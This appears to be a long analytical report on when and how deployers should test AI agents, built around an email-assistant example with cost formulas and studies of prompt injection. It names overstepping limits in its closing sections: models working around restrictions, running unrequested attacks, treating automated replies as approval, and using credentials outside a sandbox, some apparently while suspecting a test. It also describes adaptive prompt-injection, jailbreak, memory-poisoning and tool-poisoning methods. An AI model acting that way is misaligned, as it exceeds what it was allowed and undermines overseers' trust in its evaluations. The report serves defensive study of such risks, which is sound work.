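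The rule comes from comparing expected costs with and without a test. Without a test, the deployer can expect to pay *q*(*F*₁ + *L*). With a test, it pays *C* + *D* for certain. If the weakness exists, it also pays *F*₀ when the test finds it and *F*₁ + *L* when the test misses it. The expected benefit of testing is therefore *F*₁ + *L* − *F*₀ multiplied by *q* × *d*, the chance that the test finds the weakness.

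All the inputs in this example are illustrative. There is a 60% chance that the weakness exists, and the test finds half of such weaknesses, so *q* × *d* is 0.3. A repair costs $5,000 before launch and $10,000 after, the test costs $25,000, and there is no delay.

| Expected loss before discovery (*L*) | Expected benefit | Cost of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.3 × $105,000 = $31,500 | $25,000 | The test pays |
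| $20,000 | 0.3 × $25,000 = $7,500 | $25,000 | The test does not pay |

The break-even point is an expected loss of about $78,000. With these numbers, the cheaper repair accounts for only $1,500 of the benefit in either case. The rest comes from avoiding the loss.

The next table uses the same example to show how much depends on the disputed ratios. It changes only the cost of the late repair, keeping the loss at the lower figure of $20,000 and the early repair at $5,000.

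| Late repair compared with early repair | *F*₁ | Expected benefit | Does a $25,000 test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | $6,500 | $6,450 | No |
| 5 times | $25,000 | $12,000 | No |
| 16 times | $80,000 | $28,500 | Yes |
| 100 times | $500,000 | $154,500 | Yes |

Without any expected loss, repair costs alone justify the test only if a repair after launch costs about 18 times as much as one before. An expected loss of $20,000 lowers that ratio to about 14. A seller who assumes a ratio of 100 can therefore justify the test without estimating the loss. At a ratio of five, the figure from the survey on engineering software, the deployer needs another reason to test.

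The rule also works with Cabirou's breach figure if that figure is multiplied by a probability. If there is a 2% chance that the weakness leads to an average breach before anyone repairs it, *L* is $97,600 and the test is worth its cost, but at 0.4%, *L* is $19,520 and the test is not. The deployer can't tell from IBM's average which probability is closer to the real one.

Delaying the launch can make testing cost more than it saves. The email assistant would earn $5,000 a week, so testing costs $30,000 in total with a one-week delay and $35,000 with a two-week delay. In the example with the larger loss, testing still saves money with a one-week delay but not with a two-week delay. NIST notes that a late product can miss its entire chance to earn revenue, but adds that such losses are notoriously hard to measure.

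The rule covers a single weakness, but in a real test, testers look for many at once. With four independent weaknesses like the one in the cheaper example, the benefit is $30,000, which is more than the test costs. Attacks that a single repair would stop count as one weakness. The rule also assumes that someone eventually discovers every weakness once the agent is in use. If that is uncertain, the deployer should multiply *F*₁ by the probability of discovery.

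The inputs *q* and *d* are the hardest to estimate, and a seller of tests has a reason to overstate both. A deployer can roughly estimate *q* × *d* directly by asking the seller what share of its earlier tests of similar agents led to a repair, as long as the seller includes the tests that found nothing.

### Launching early with narrow permissions

A test with *d* = 0.5 misses half the weaknesses. In the example with the larger loss, the deployer spends $25,000 and can still expect to lose $30,000 from the weaknesses the test missed. The best argument for launching early is that narrow permissions reduce the loss from every weakness they cover, including those no tester has thought of.

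Suppose the email assistant only drafts payments at first, and the owner sends them herself. The expected loss falls from $100,000 to $20,000 rather than to zero, because some owners will approve a false payment without checking it. As before, the deployer loses $10,000 in income by charging half price for four weeks.

| Choice | Test | Income given up | Expected repairs | Expected loss | Total |
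|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full permissions, no test | $0 | $0 | $6,000 | $60,000 | $66,000 |
| Full permissions after a test | $25,000 | $0 | $4,500 | $30,000 | $59,500 |
| Drafts only, no test | $0 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 |
| Drafts only after a test | $25,000 | $10,000 | $4,500 | $6,000 | $45,500 |

Launching an untested agent that can only write drafts costs less than half as much as testing an agent and launching it with full permissions. The deployer also learns from real invoices and real hostile emails. NIST wrote in 2002 that even after substantial testing, developers of ordinary software don't know how a product will perform until it is used in real conditions.

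The comparison assumes that the weakness is discovered while the restriction is still in place. If it isn't, the larger loss becomes possible again as soon as the assistant can pay on its own, and the deployer has to decide at that point whether to run the test. The deployer can also keep the restriction for longer, but at $2,500 a week in lost income, limiting the assistant to drafts is the cheaper choice for about 16 weeks.

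Narrow permissions reduce some harms but not others. An assistant that can't send payments can still read the whole mailbox, and Radware's attack on ChatGPT needed only an agent that could read mail and open a connection to the internet. The drafting version also doesn't protect a database that holds the keys to every mailbox. For weaknesses like these, the expected loss is as high from the first day as it would be with full permissions, and so the argument for testing before launch is just as strong.

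### Who bears the loss

The deployer chooses when to launch, but other people bear part of *L*. Suppose that of the $100,000 in expected losses, the deployer bears $20,000 in refunds and lost business, and its customers and others bear $80,000. If the deployer counts only its own share, the test costs $25,000 and brings a benefit of $7,500, so it skips the test and is $17,500 better off. The others' expected losses are $24,000 higher than if it had tested, so everyone together is $6,500 worse off.

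This division of costs is common in software. Users bear $38.3 billion, or 64%, of the $59.5 billion in NIST's national estimate, through their efforts to avoid errors and deal with the consequences. NIST lists the limited liability of software vendors among the causes of poor quality. Errors can also cost smaller users more relative to their size. In the financial survey, errors cost credit unions $318 for every million dollars of deposits and loans, compared with $98 for banks. Industry experts told RTI that smaller firms have less expertise and wait longer for help from the vendor. Many of the email assistant's customers are also small firms.

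Customers can accept the risk of an early launch in exchange for a lower price only if they know about the risk. They can't inspect the harness, and NIST points out that even the developer sometimes doesn't know the quality of its own product. Customers are better off if the deployer tells them which tests it has skipped and lets them keep the payment tool switched off.

The deployer can also promise to refund every wrong payment the assistant makes. The deployer then bears most of the loss, which makes the test worth buying again. A refund helps less with leaked data, because a customer whose negotiating position leaks to a competitor may never be able to prove how much she lost.

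Delay also harms customers, and a fair calculation includes that harm. Each customer pays about $1 a week, so if the assistant is worth $2 a week to each of them, a one-week delay costs the 5,000 customers $5,000 in total, on top of the deployer's $5,000 in lost income. The test and the delay then cost $35,000, more than the $31,500 benefit, so counting everyone's interests can also favour an earlier launch.

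But some of the people who bear the risk are not customers. A supplier may wait weeks for money that the assistant has sent to a thief. The assistant may leak an employee's medical note along with the rest of the mailbox. Neither of them chose the assistant or received a discount for trying an early version.

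## How do new attack methods change the risk of an agent that has not changed?

A clean test result describes how an agent responded to the attacks its testers knew. The agent, including the version of the rented model it uses, may then stay the same for a year while attackers learn new methods.

The effect is easiest to see if the hostile emails are sorted by method. Suppose *N* hostile emails reach the email assistant's customers in a year, a share *s*₁ of them use the first method, and that method succeeds with probability *p*₁. The expected number of successful attacks is

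*N* × (*s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + …).

In an unchanged agent, each method's chance of success, *p*, is the same as on launch day, even for methods nobody has thought of yet. Only the share of attacks that use each method changes. Suppose all 50,000 hostile emails in the first year use old methods that succeed 0.01% of the time, causing five wrong payments. Then someone publishes a method that works on this assistant 5% of the time, and attackers use it in 2% of their emails. Those 1,000 emails cause 50 wrong payments, and the other 49,000 still cause about five. At $2,000 per wrong payment, the expected loss rises from $10,000 to about $110,000 a year, even though the launch test was accurate for every attack it covered.

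How long a test result stays valid therefore depends on whether the testers tried the methods with a high *p*, including those that attackers weren't using yet. Fixed collections of known attacks cover these methods poorly.

### Known attacks and attacks made for the target

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

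| Type | Defences | How they work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request after the outside text, or add wording optimised against known attacks | 95% or more |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
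| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 95% for MELON |

One of the two secret checks, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The other, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the outside text probably caused them.

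All the adaptive attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, keeps the best attempts and revises them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which words to change. It needs access to those numbers, and the researchers consider it unreliable.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second model writes the attacks and learns from its scores.
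- The search attack has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario.
- For the human attack, the researchers held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

They chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. For a fairer comparison, they ran the same two attacks against several defences on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks. One was a fixed attack text supplied with AgentDojo, and the other was the search.

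| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
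| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A deployer who relied on the fixed attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no defence. The fixed attack's success rates were all zero, so the deployer also could not have used them to compare the defences. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on this model from 75% to 47%, while PromptGuard made no difference.

The comparison favours the search because it sets hundreds of tries against a single template. A larger fixed collection would have found more. But the successful searches were cheap. Half of them needed no more than 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and the defence, and 110 tries cost $55 at the email assistant's 50 cents a run.

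The search took known tricks, such as disguising a command as an administrative step, and fitted them to the target. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks it produced. An agent can therefore pass a test of known attacks and fail against the same ideas in different words, even if no one has discovered a new strategy.

The attackers in this study knew more than a stranger who emails the assistant would. They could see how confident each detector was that a text was hostile, and the researchers assumed that they knew the defence's design and had plenty of computing power. When MELON protected a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with its published description. Publishing a defence's design can therefore make it weaker.

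Human participants broke all 29 of the scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search broke 69%. This comparison overstates the participants' advantage, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search got only one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is mainly evidence that many independent attackers are more effective than one, and an agent with a public email address also faces many independent attackers.

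The researchers left out one group of defences, in which the harness fixes the sequence of tool calls before the model reads any outside text. Against these defences, the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks, because the right tool calls often depend on the contents of an email. Where they fit, no new wording can add a tool call to the plan. The email assistant's list of approved payees has a similar advantage. A test showing that the harness refuses to pay any other account stays valid when attackers learn to write better emails, as long as nobody changes the list or the code.

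A US government evaluation from January 2025 shows the same gap for a single model. CAISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this version. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on others, so that an attack could not succeed just because it was tailored to one task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat environments without adjustment.

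CAISI separately measured the effect of repeated attempts. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The gain is smaller than the formula for independent attempts predicts because some tasks were much harder than others, as in the Gray Swan benchmarks. Repeating an old method helps an attacker somewhat, but a new method can work on tasks where repetition achieves little.

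The models in both studies are now old, and the percentages don't carry over to current ones.

### How one discovery spreads

An attack that one person discovers often works in other scenarios and on other models, so few attackers need to invent their own. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found that one participant in the arena wrote all 63 successful attacks that used the simulated-world template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants found templates that worked widely. CAISI suggests that such attacks may exploit a shared weakness in how the models follow instructions.

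After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. The results depended on which model each attack had originally succeeded against.

| Model the attack had beaten | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44% to 81% | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Over 10% on every model except Opus | 1% to 5% |
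| Qwen3 VL 235B | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models | 0% |

Attacks that beat the most robust model also worked on many others, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The 44% to 81% success rate is high, given that an attack doesn't always work a second time even on the model it first beat. For the Claude and GPT models, these repeat attempts succeeded half the time or somewhat more. An attack that beat Opus was therefore roughly as likely to work on another company's model as a repeated attack usually is to work on its original target.

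However, there are only 44 of these attacks, and they come from the scenarios in which participants could break Opus. Those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model, which would raise the transfer rate even if the attacks were no stronger than others.

If the email assistant runs on a weaker model, its deployer has to follow attacks discovered on stronger models, because attackers can reuse them immediately. A deployer on a strong model can largely ignore attacks that work only on weak models, and should avoid testing with them. The organisers have published 95 of the successful attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that had failed on every closed model. That was sensible for publication, but a deployer who tested one of those closed models with them would get a nearly perfect score and learn almost nothing.

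The same spread appears in commercial products. In July 2026, the security firm LayerX published an attack that persuades an AI browser that it is inside a game. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* reports that it worked on six browsers. Participants in the arena had used a similar idea, the simulated world, months earlier, so a tester who had tried new versions of that template might have found the weakness first. In August, researchers from Zenity showed that instructions hidden in calendar invitations, emails or social media posts could misdirect five AI browsers. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, only Google fixed everything Zenity reported, which left users of the other four browsers with publicly known weaknesses.

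Repairs can also give attackers information. Meged, who repeatedly broke the default setup of Anthropic's coding agent, told Help Net Security that he learned from each repair where the boundary had moved and so where to look next. He used the same techniques on coding agents from Google and OpenAI. In every case, he said, the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness decided what to trust, and prompt injection was only a way to deliver the attack.

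### Attacks through memory, tools and other software

New attacks don't have to involve better wording. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four studies that appeared within about ten days in July 2026 and argues that they expose the same flaw. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) summarises all four and links them to the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. That combination explains why the attacks matter, but they enter by different routes, and a test before launch could have covered some better than others.

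The first was a fault in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension runs one of nine built-in tasks when it registers a click on a certain button, and three of those tasks read the user's mail, documents or calendar. It doesn't check whether a person made the click, so another installed extension can imitate one. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) explains that the user must approve the task by default, but not after switching on "Act without asking". The fault had not been fixed as of 14 July.

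A test before release could have found this fault, since checking for simulated clicks is ordinary software testing. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports that Manifold Security, which discovered the fault, found the relevant code unchanged in eight later versions of the extension and reproduced the attack with three Claude models. After the discovery, anyone could read how to attack the extension, though it had been just as vulnerable before.

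Manifold also reported a second weakness, which shows how a correct judgement can go out of date. The extension's side panel skips all approvals if its address contains a certain setting. At present only the extension can create such an address, and Anthropic classified the finding as informational. A careful tester might have classified it the same way at launch. If someone later finds a way to create that address from outside the extension, an attacker could use it to read the user's mail without any approval.

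The second July attack used an email to poison the agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a similar threat from web pages, where hidden text becomes a "fact" that the agent uses weeks later in unrelated tasks. A launch test that runs over several sessions can cover this kind of attack. But a new copy of the email assistant has empty notes, while a customer's assistant may have hundreds of entries after a year. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the firm Conscia says that testing an assistant in one sitting shows "very little" about how it behaves after weeks of accumulated memory. Testers can fill the copy's notes with a year of invented entries, but they have to guess what customers will store.

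Kasabji adds that security researchers, rather than criminals, have carried out most of the known memory attacks. In the formula, *p* may already be high while *s* is still near zero, so a deployer has time to act before the losses appear. He recommends recording where each memory came from and letting unverified ones expire. If the assistant deletes unverified bank details after 30 days, an attacker who plants a false account number in March can't use it in May.

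Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than ten malicious examples can make a model write vulnerable code, even for new tasks, while the model seems to work normally. If the examples reach the model before launch, testers can catch the effect only by inspecting the code it writes, because that code may run without errors. If they arrive later, for example in files the agent learns from, a test at launch will miss them. This attack is less of a risk to the email assistant, which doesn't write software.

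The fourth concerned connectors, which link an assistant to outside services such as file storage. PromptArmor, which sells a service that tracks connectors, followed those for ChatGPT and Claude for six weeks. The rate in the title of its report, *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, counts changes across all of them. ThreatCluster's *AI Connectors Expand Security Risks for Enterprises* (2026) gives the more useful figure that 37% of 2,517 connectors changed during that time. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, some of which can destroy data. If an assistant uses five connectors and each independently has a 37% chance of changing within six weeks, there is a 90% chance that at least one will change.

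A launch test can't cover tools that don't exist yet, but the deployer can block them. According to PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can choose to disable any action that a connector adds later. This setting presumably doesn't stop the connector's owner from rewriting an existing tool's description, which the model also reads.

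Some tools are malicious from the start, with descriptions that contain instructions meant for the agent. This is called tool poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security, a software security vendor, looked for it in 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components included MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a common standard, and skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of tasks. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the flagged MCP servers and 26% of the flagged skills.

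These are shares of the components that Ox had already flagged as suspicious, so they don't mean that one server in five is poisoned. If Ox flagged 1% of all servers, for example, 0.22% of all servers would have poisoned instructions.

Ox's other figures are more helpful for judging what a test before launch can do. It reports that 82%, which must mean 82% of flagged components, were malicious in the first version it observed, so a deployer who checked those before connecting them had a chance to notice. The check has to include reading the instructions, because none of the flagged skills ran code during installation, which a conventional scanner might catch. But 67% ran on the publisher's own computers, where outsiders can't verify the code and may not notice when it changes.

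### How quickly does a test result go out of date?

No published study appears to have measured how new attack methods change the risk of an unchanged agent. Such a study would have to keep a copy of an agent unchanged for a year or more and attack it every month with the methods that had appeared since the last round. Each attack would have to be run several times.

The studies of adaptive attacks don't measure how the risk to an unchanged agent changes over time. Nasr and colleagues and CAISI compared fixed and tailored attacks against the same systems, and the tailored attacks used mostly familiar ideas. Much of the difference between the 11% and 81% success rates was therefore probably there when Anthropic released the model, so it shows how much the earlier test missed rather than how quickly its results became outdated. PromptArmor measured changes in tools over time, but not changes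 in the success of attacks.

The arena may eventually provide better evidence, because its organisers aim to repeat it every quarter. But they intend to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, so a change in the success rate could come from better attackers, stronger models or easier scenarios. Including one old model and a few old scenarios in every round would separate the effect of better attackers from the other two.

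Without such data, a seller's claim that a test result is valid for twelve months rests on convention rather than evidence. The result is also unlikely to lose validity at a steady rate, because the risk to an unchanged agent can stay level for months and then jump in a day when someone publishes an attack that happens to work on it.

Scores on fixed test sets can also improve while the agents remain easy to attack, because developers train models on published attacks and the models then resist those attacks in particular. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. A falling attack success rate on an old test set may therefore mean only that the developer trained the model on the attacks in that set.

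A deployer can make a test result easier to judge later by recording which types of attack the testers tried, the date of the newest one, and whether they adapted their attacks to the agent. When a new method appears in the news, the email assistant's engineers can check whether the launch test included anything like it. If it didn't, they can try the method on a copy of the assistant that afternoon, before attackers have had much time to use it.

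## What does a stronger model or a new tool do to the risk?

Switching the email assistant to a stronger model or connecting a new tool can change how often an attack succeeds, how much a hijacked assistant can do, and what harm the assistant does when nobody is attacking it. The attack success rate measures only the first of these, so an upgrade can look safer than it is.

The expected loss in a year is

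*E* = *N* × *p* × *L* + *R* × *u* × *M*.

The first part is the earlier estimate of the loss from attacks, and the second is the loss from runs that do harm without an attacker. *R* is the number of runs, *u* is the chance that a run does such harm, and *M* is the average loss when it does.

Suppose the deployer adopts a model that resists more attacks, and so it lets the assistant pay larger invoices without asking for approval. The figures in this table are illustrative.

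| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hostile email succeeds (*p*) | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Successful attacks among 50,000 emails | 5 | 2 |
| Average loss from a success (*L*) | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss from attacks | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Harmful runs without an attacker, among 260,000 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Average loss from such a run (*M*) | $500 | $2,000 |
| Loss without an attacker | $1,300 | $5,200 |
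| Total expected loss | $11,300 | $25,200 |

The attack success rate falls by 60%, but the expected loss more than doubles. With the old payment limit, the new model would have reduced the total to $5,300. The higher limit caused the increase, and the deployer raised it because the attack success rate looked good.

### Do stronger models resist attacks better?

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, more capable models were slightly harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation of −0.31. Differences in capability therefore account for about a tenth of the variation in attack success.

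The correlation was not statistically significant. If capability and attack success were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). But with only 13 models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 would have passed the usual 5% test, so the arena's results don't rule out a moderate relationship.

The link between capability and resistance to attack is clearer among models from one developer. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the stronger Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three. Across developers, training seems to matter more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

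The organisers also reran their collection of 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part in the competition. The attacks worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because participants had written some of the attacks against it, at most nine for each of the 41 scenarios, or 369 in total. Even if all 369 worked again, excluding them would lower its rate only to about 36%, still about twice Gemini 3 Pro's.

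Nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, however, so the 16% says little about how well it resists adaptive attacks.

A weak model can also look robust because it fails at the attacker's task as often as at the user's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 11 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, in one harness. In one of the two tests, attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded 4.6% of the time, but the model completed only 21.7% of its ordinary tasks even without an attack. Replacing such a model with a more competent one could raise the attack success rate, because the new model could finish what the attacker asked for.

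### Prompt-injection results from one model to the next

Developers publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. The table combines results from these cards with the Gray Swan results from earlier sections. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the comparison for Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

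| Date | Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% in one attempt, 63% within 100 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | One of Anthropic's tests, without safeguards | 17.8% in one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 3.77% |
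| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Every prompt-injection test in its card | Similar to Claude Opus 5 or better |

The newer models generally do better, but most of the rows can't be compared with each other. For example, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is almost four times its predecessor's, but the two rates come from different tests. Safeguards reduce the rate for Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

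A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. In the results that Schneier on Security reported, 20.0% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts. OpenAI's card for Astra gives 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts, probably because Gray Swan had changed the collection of attacks. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% may therefore come from different versions of the benchmark.

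The safest comparisons are between models in the same card. Upgrading from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra cut the attack success rate 18-fold on OpenAI's own test, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but only about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two tests count differently, since Gray Swan's figure allows 15 attempts. OpenAI's test also uses attacks from GPT-Red, which Astra was trained against, so the threefold drop is a better guide to what an outside attacker would notice.

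Developers also stop running a test when models become too good at it. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests, one for connectors and one for search and function calls, because recent models almost always pass them.

An upgrade that improves most other things can still make a model easier to manipulate. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI then adjusted what the new models refuse. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so this result doesn't show that the models also became more vulnerable to hostile emails.

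Claude Opus 5.5 had similarly mixed results. It resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5, but in Anthropic's tests of agents without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

### How much a hijacked agent can do

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou argues that risks grow with agents' capabilities because agents act in the real world. A weak model that obeys a hostile email might manage one wrong payment. A stronger one could follow a longer instruction to find the largest open contract, write to the accountant in the owner's style, and then pay in several small amounts.

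The largest measured gains are in breaking into computer systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 14% of the easy tasks and Astra in 63%. On the medium tasks, the rates were 15% and 30%. The testers had asked the models to attack, so these figures measure skill rather than willingness.

This skill matters to a deployer only if the harness lets the agent use it. The email assistant can't run code or reach other computers, so switching it from Sol to Astra would hardly change what a thief could do to the company's network. If the deployer later added a tool that runs code, the same hostile email could do far more damage, and more with Astra than with Sol. Testing the new tool only with Sol would miss the additional damage possible with Astra.

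Stronger models don't necessarily hide attacks better. When participants in the arena got Claude models to take harmful actions, Haiku concealed 41.9% of its harmful actions, Sonnet 37.1% and Opus 23.7%. Amazon's newer Nova 2 Lite concealed 37.8%, more than the older Nova 1 Premier's 33.2%.

Attackers can use stronger models too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a well-defended practice network and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed. The median cost was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about eleven weeks apart.

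AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It still advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

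Such an attacker may not need to hijack the email assistant. The chance that someone steals the keys to every mailbox was assumed earlier to be one in 500 per year. If stronger models doubled that chance, the expected loss would rise by $10,000 a year, even if the deployer changed nothing.

### What the agent may do without an attacker

An agent can also do harm while trying to complete its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

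On 28 September 2026, AISI published a comparison of OpenAI's models on a security test. It ran the models in a simulated environment and told them which systems they could attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

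Several conditions limit how far this applies to ordinary agents. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour, the task itself involved hacking, and everything happened inside the simulation. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have detected that the targets weren't real and behaved differently as a result. However, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

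Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The email assistant's deployer could create the same problem by answering the assistant's questions automatically when the owner is away.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. The company placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. It deliberately made the instructions ambiguous but always left a safe way to finish the task. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction on when to ask the user before acting.

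| Harm, as a share of test runs | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

The same upgrade made unrequested attacks more than four times as common in AISI's test and harmful office actions less common in OpenAI's. Both results can be right because the tasks were so different. The office test is more relevant to the email assistant, although it comes from the developer and its difficult cases make such harm look more common than it is in normal use. AISI's result matters more for an agent that looks for security flaws.

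The upgrade should also bring a smaller improvement for a deployer whose harness already requires confirmation. Without the confirmation policy that OpenAI gives its users by default, Astra made about a sixth as many unauthorised transactions as Sol, but with the policy it made a little more than half as many.

Newer Anthropic models also showed less of another kind of overreach, which is escaping a sandbox. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.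 Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the test, which Anthropic says makes real behaviour harder to predict.

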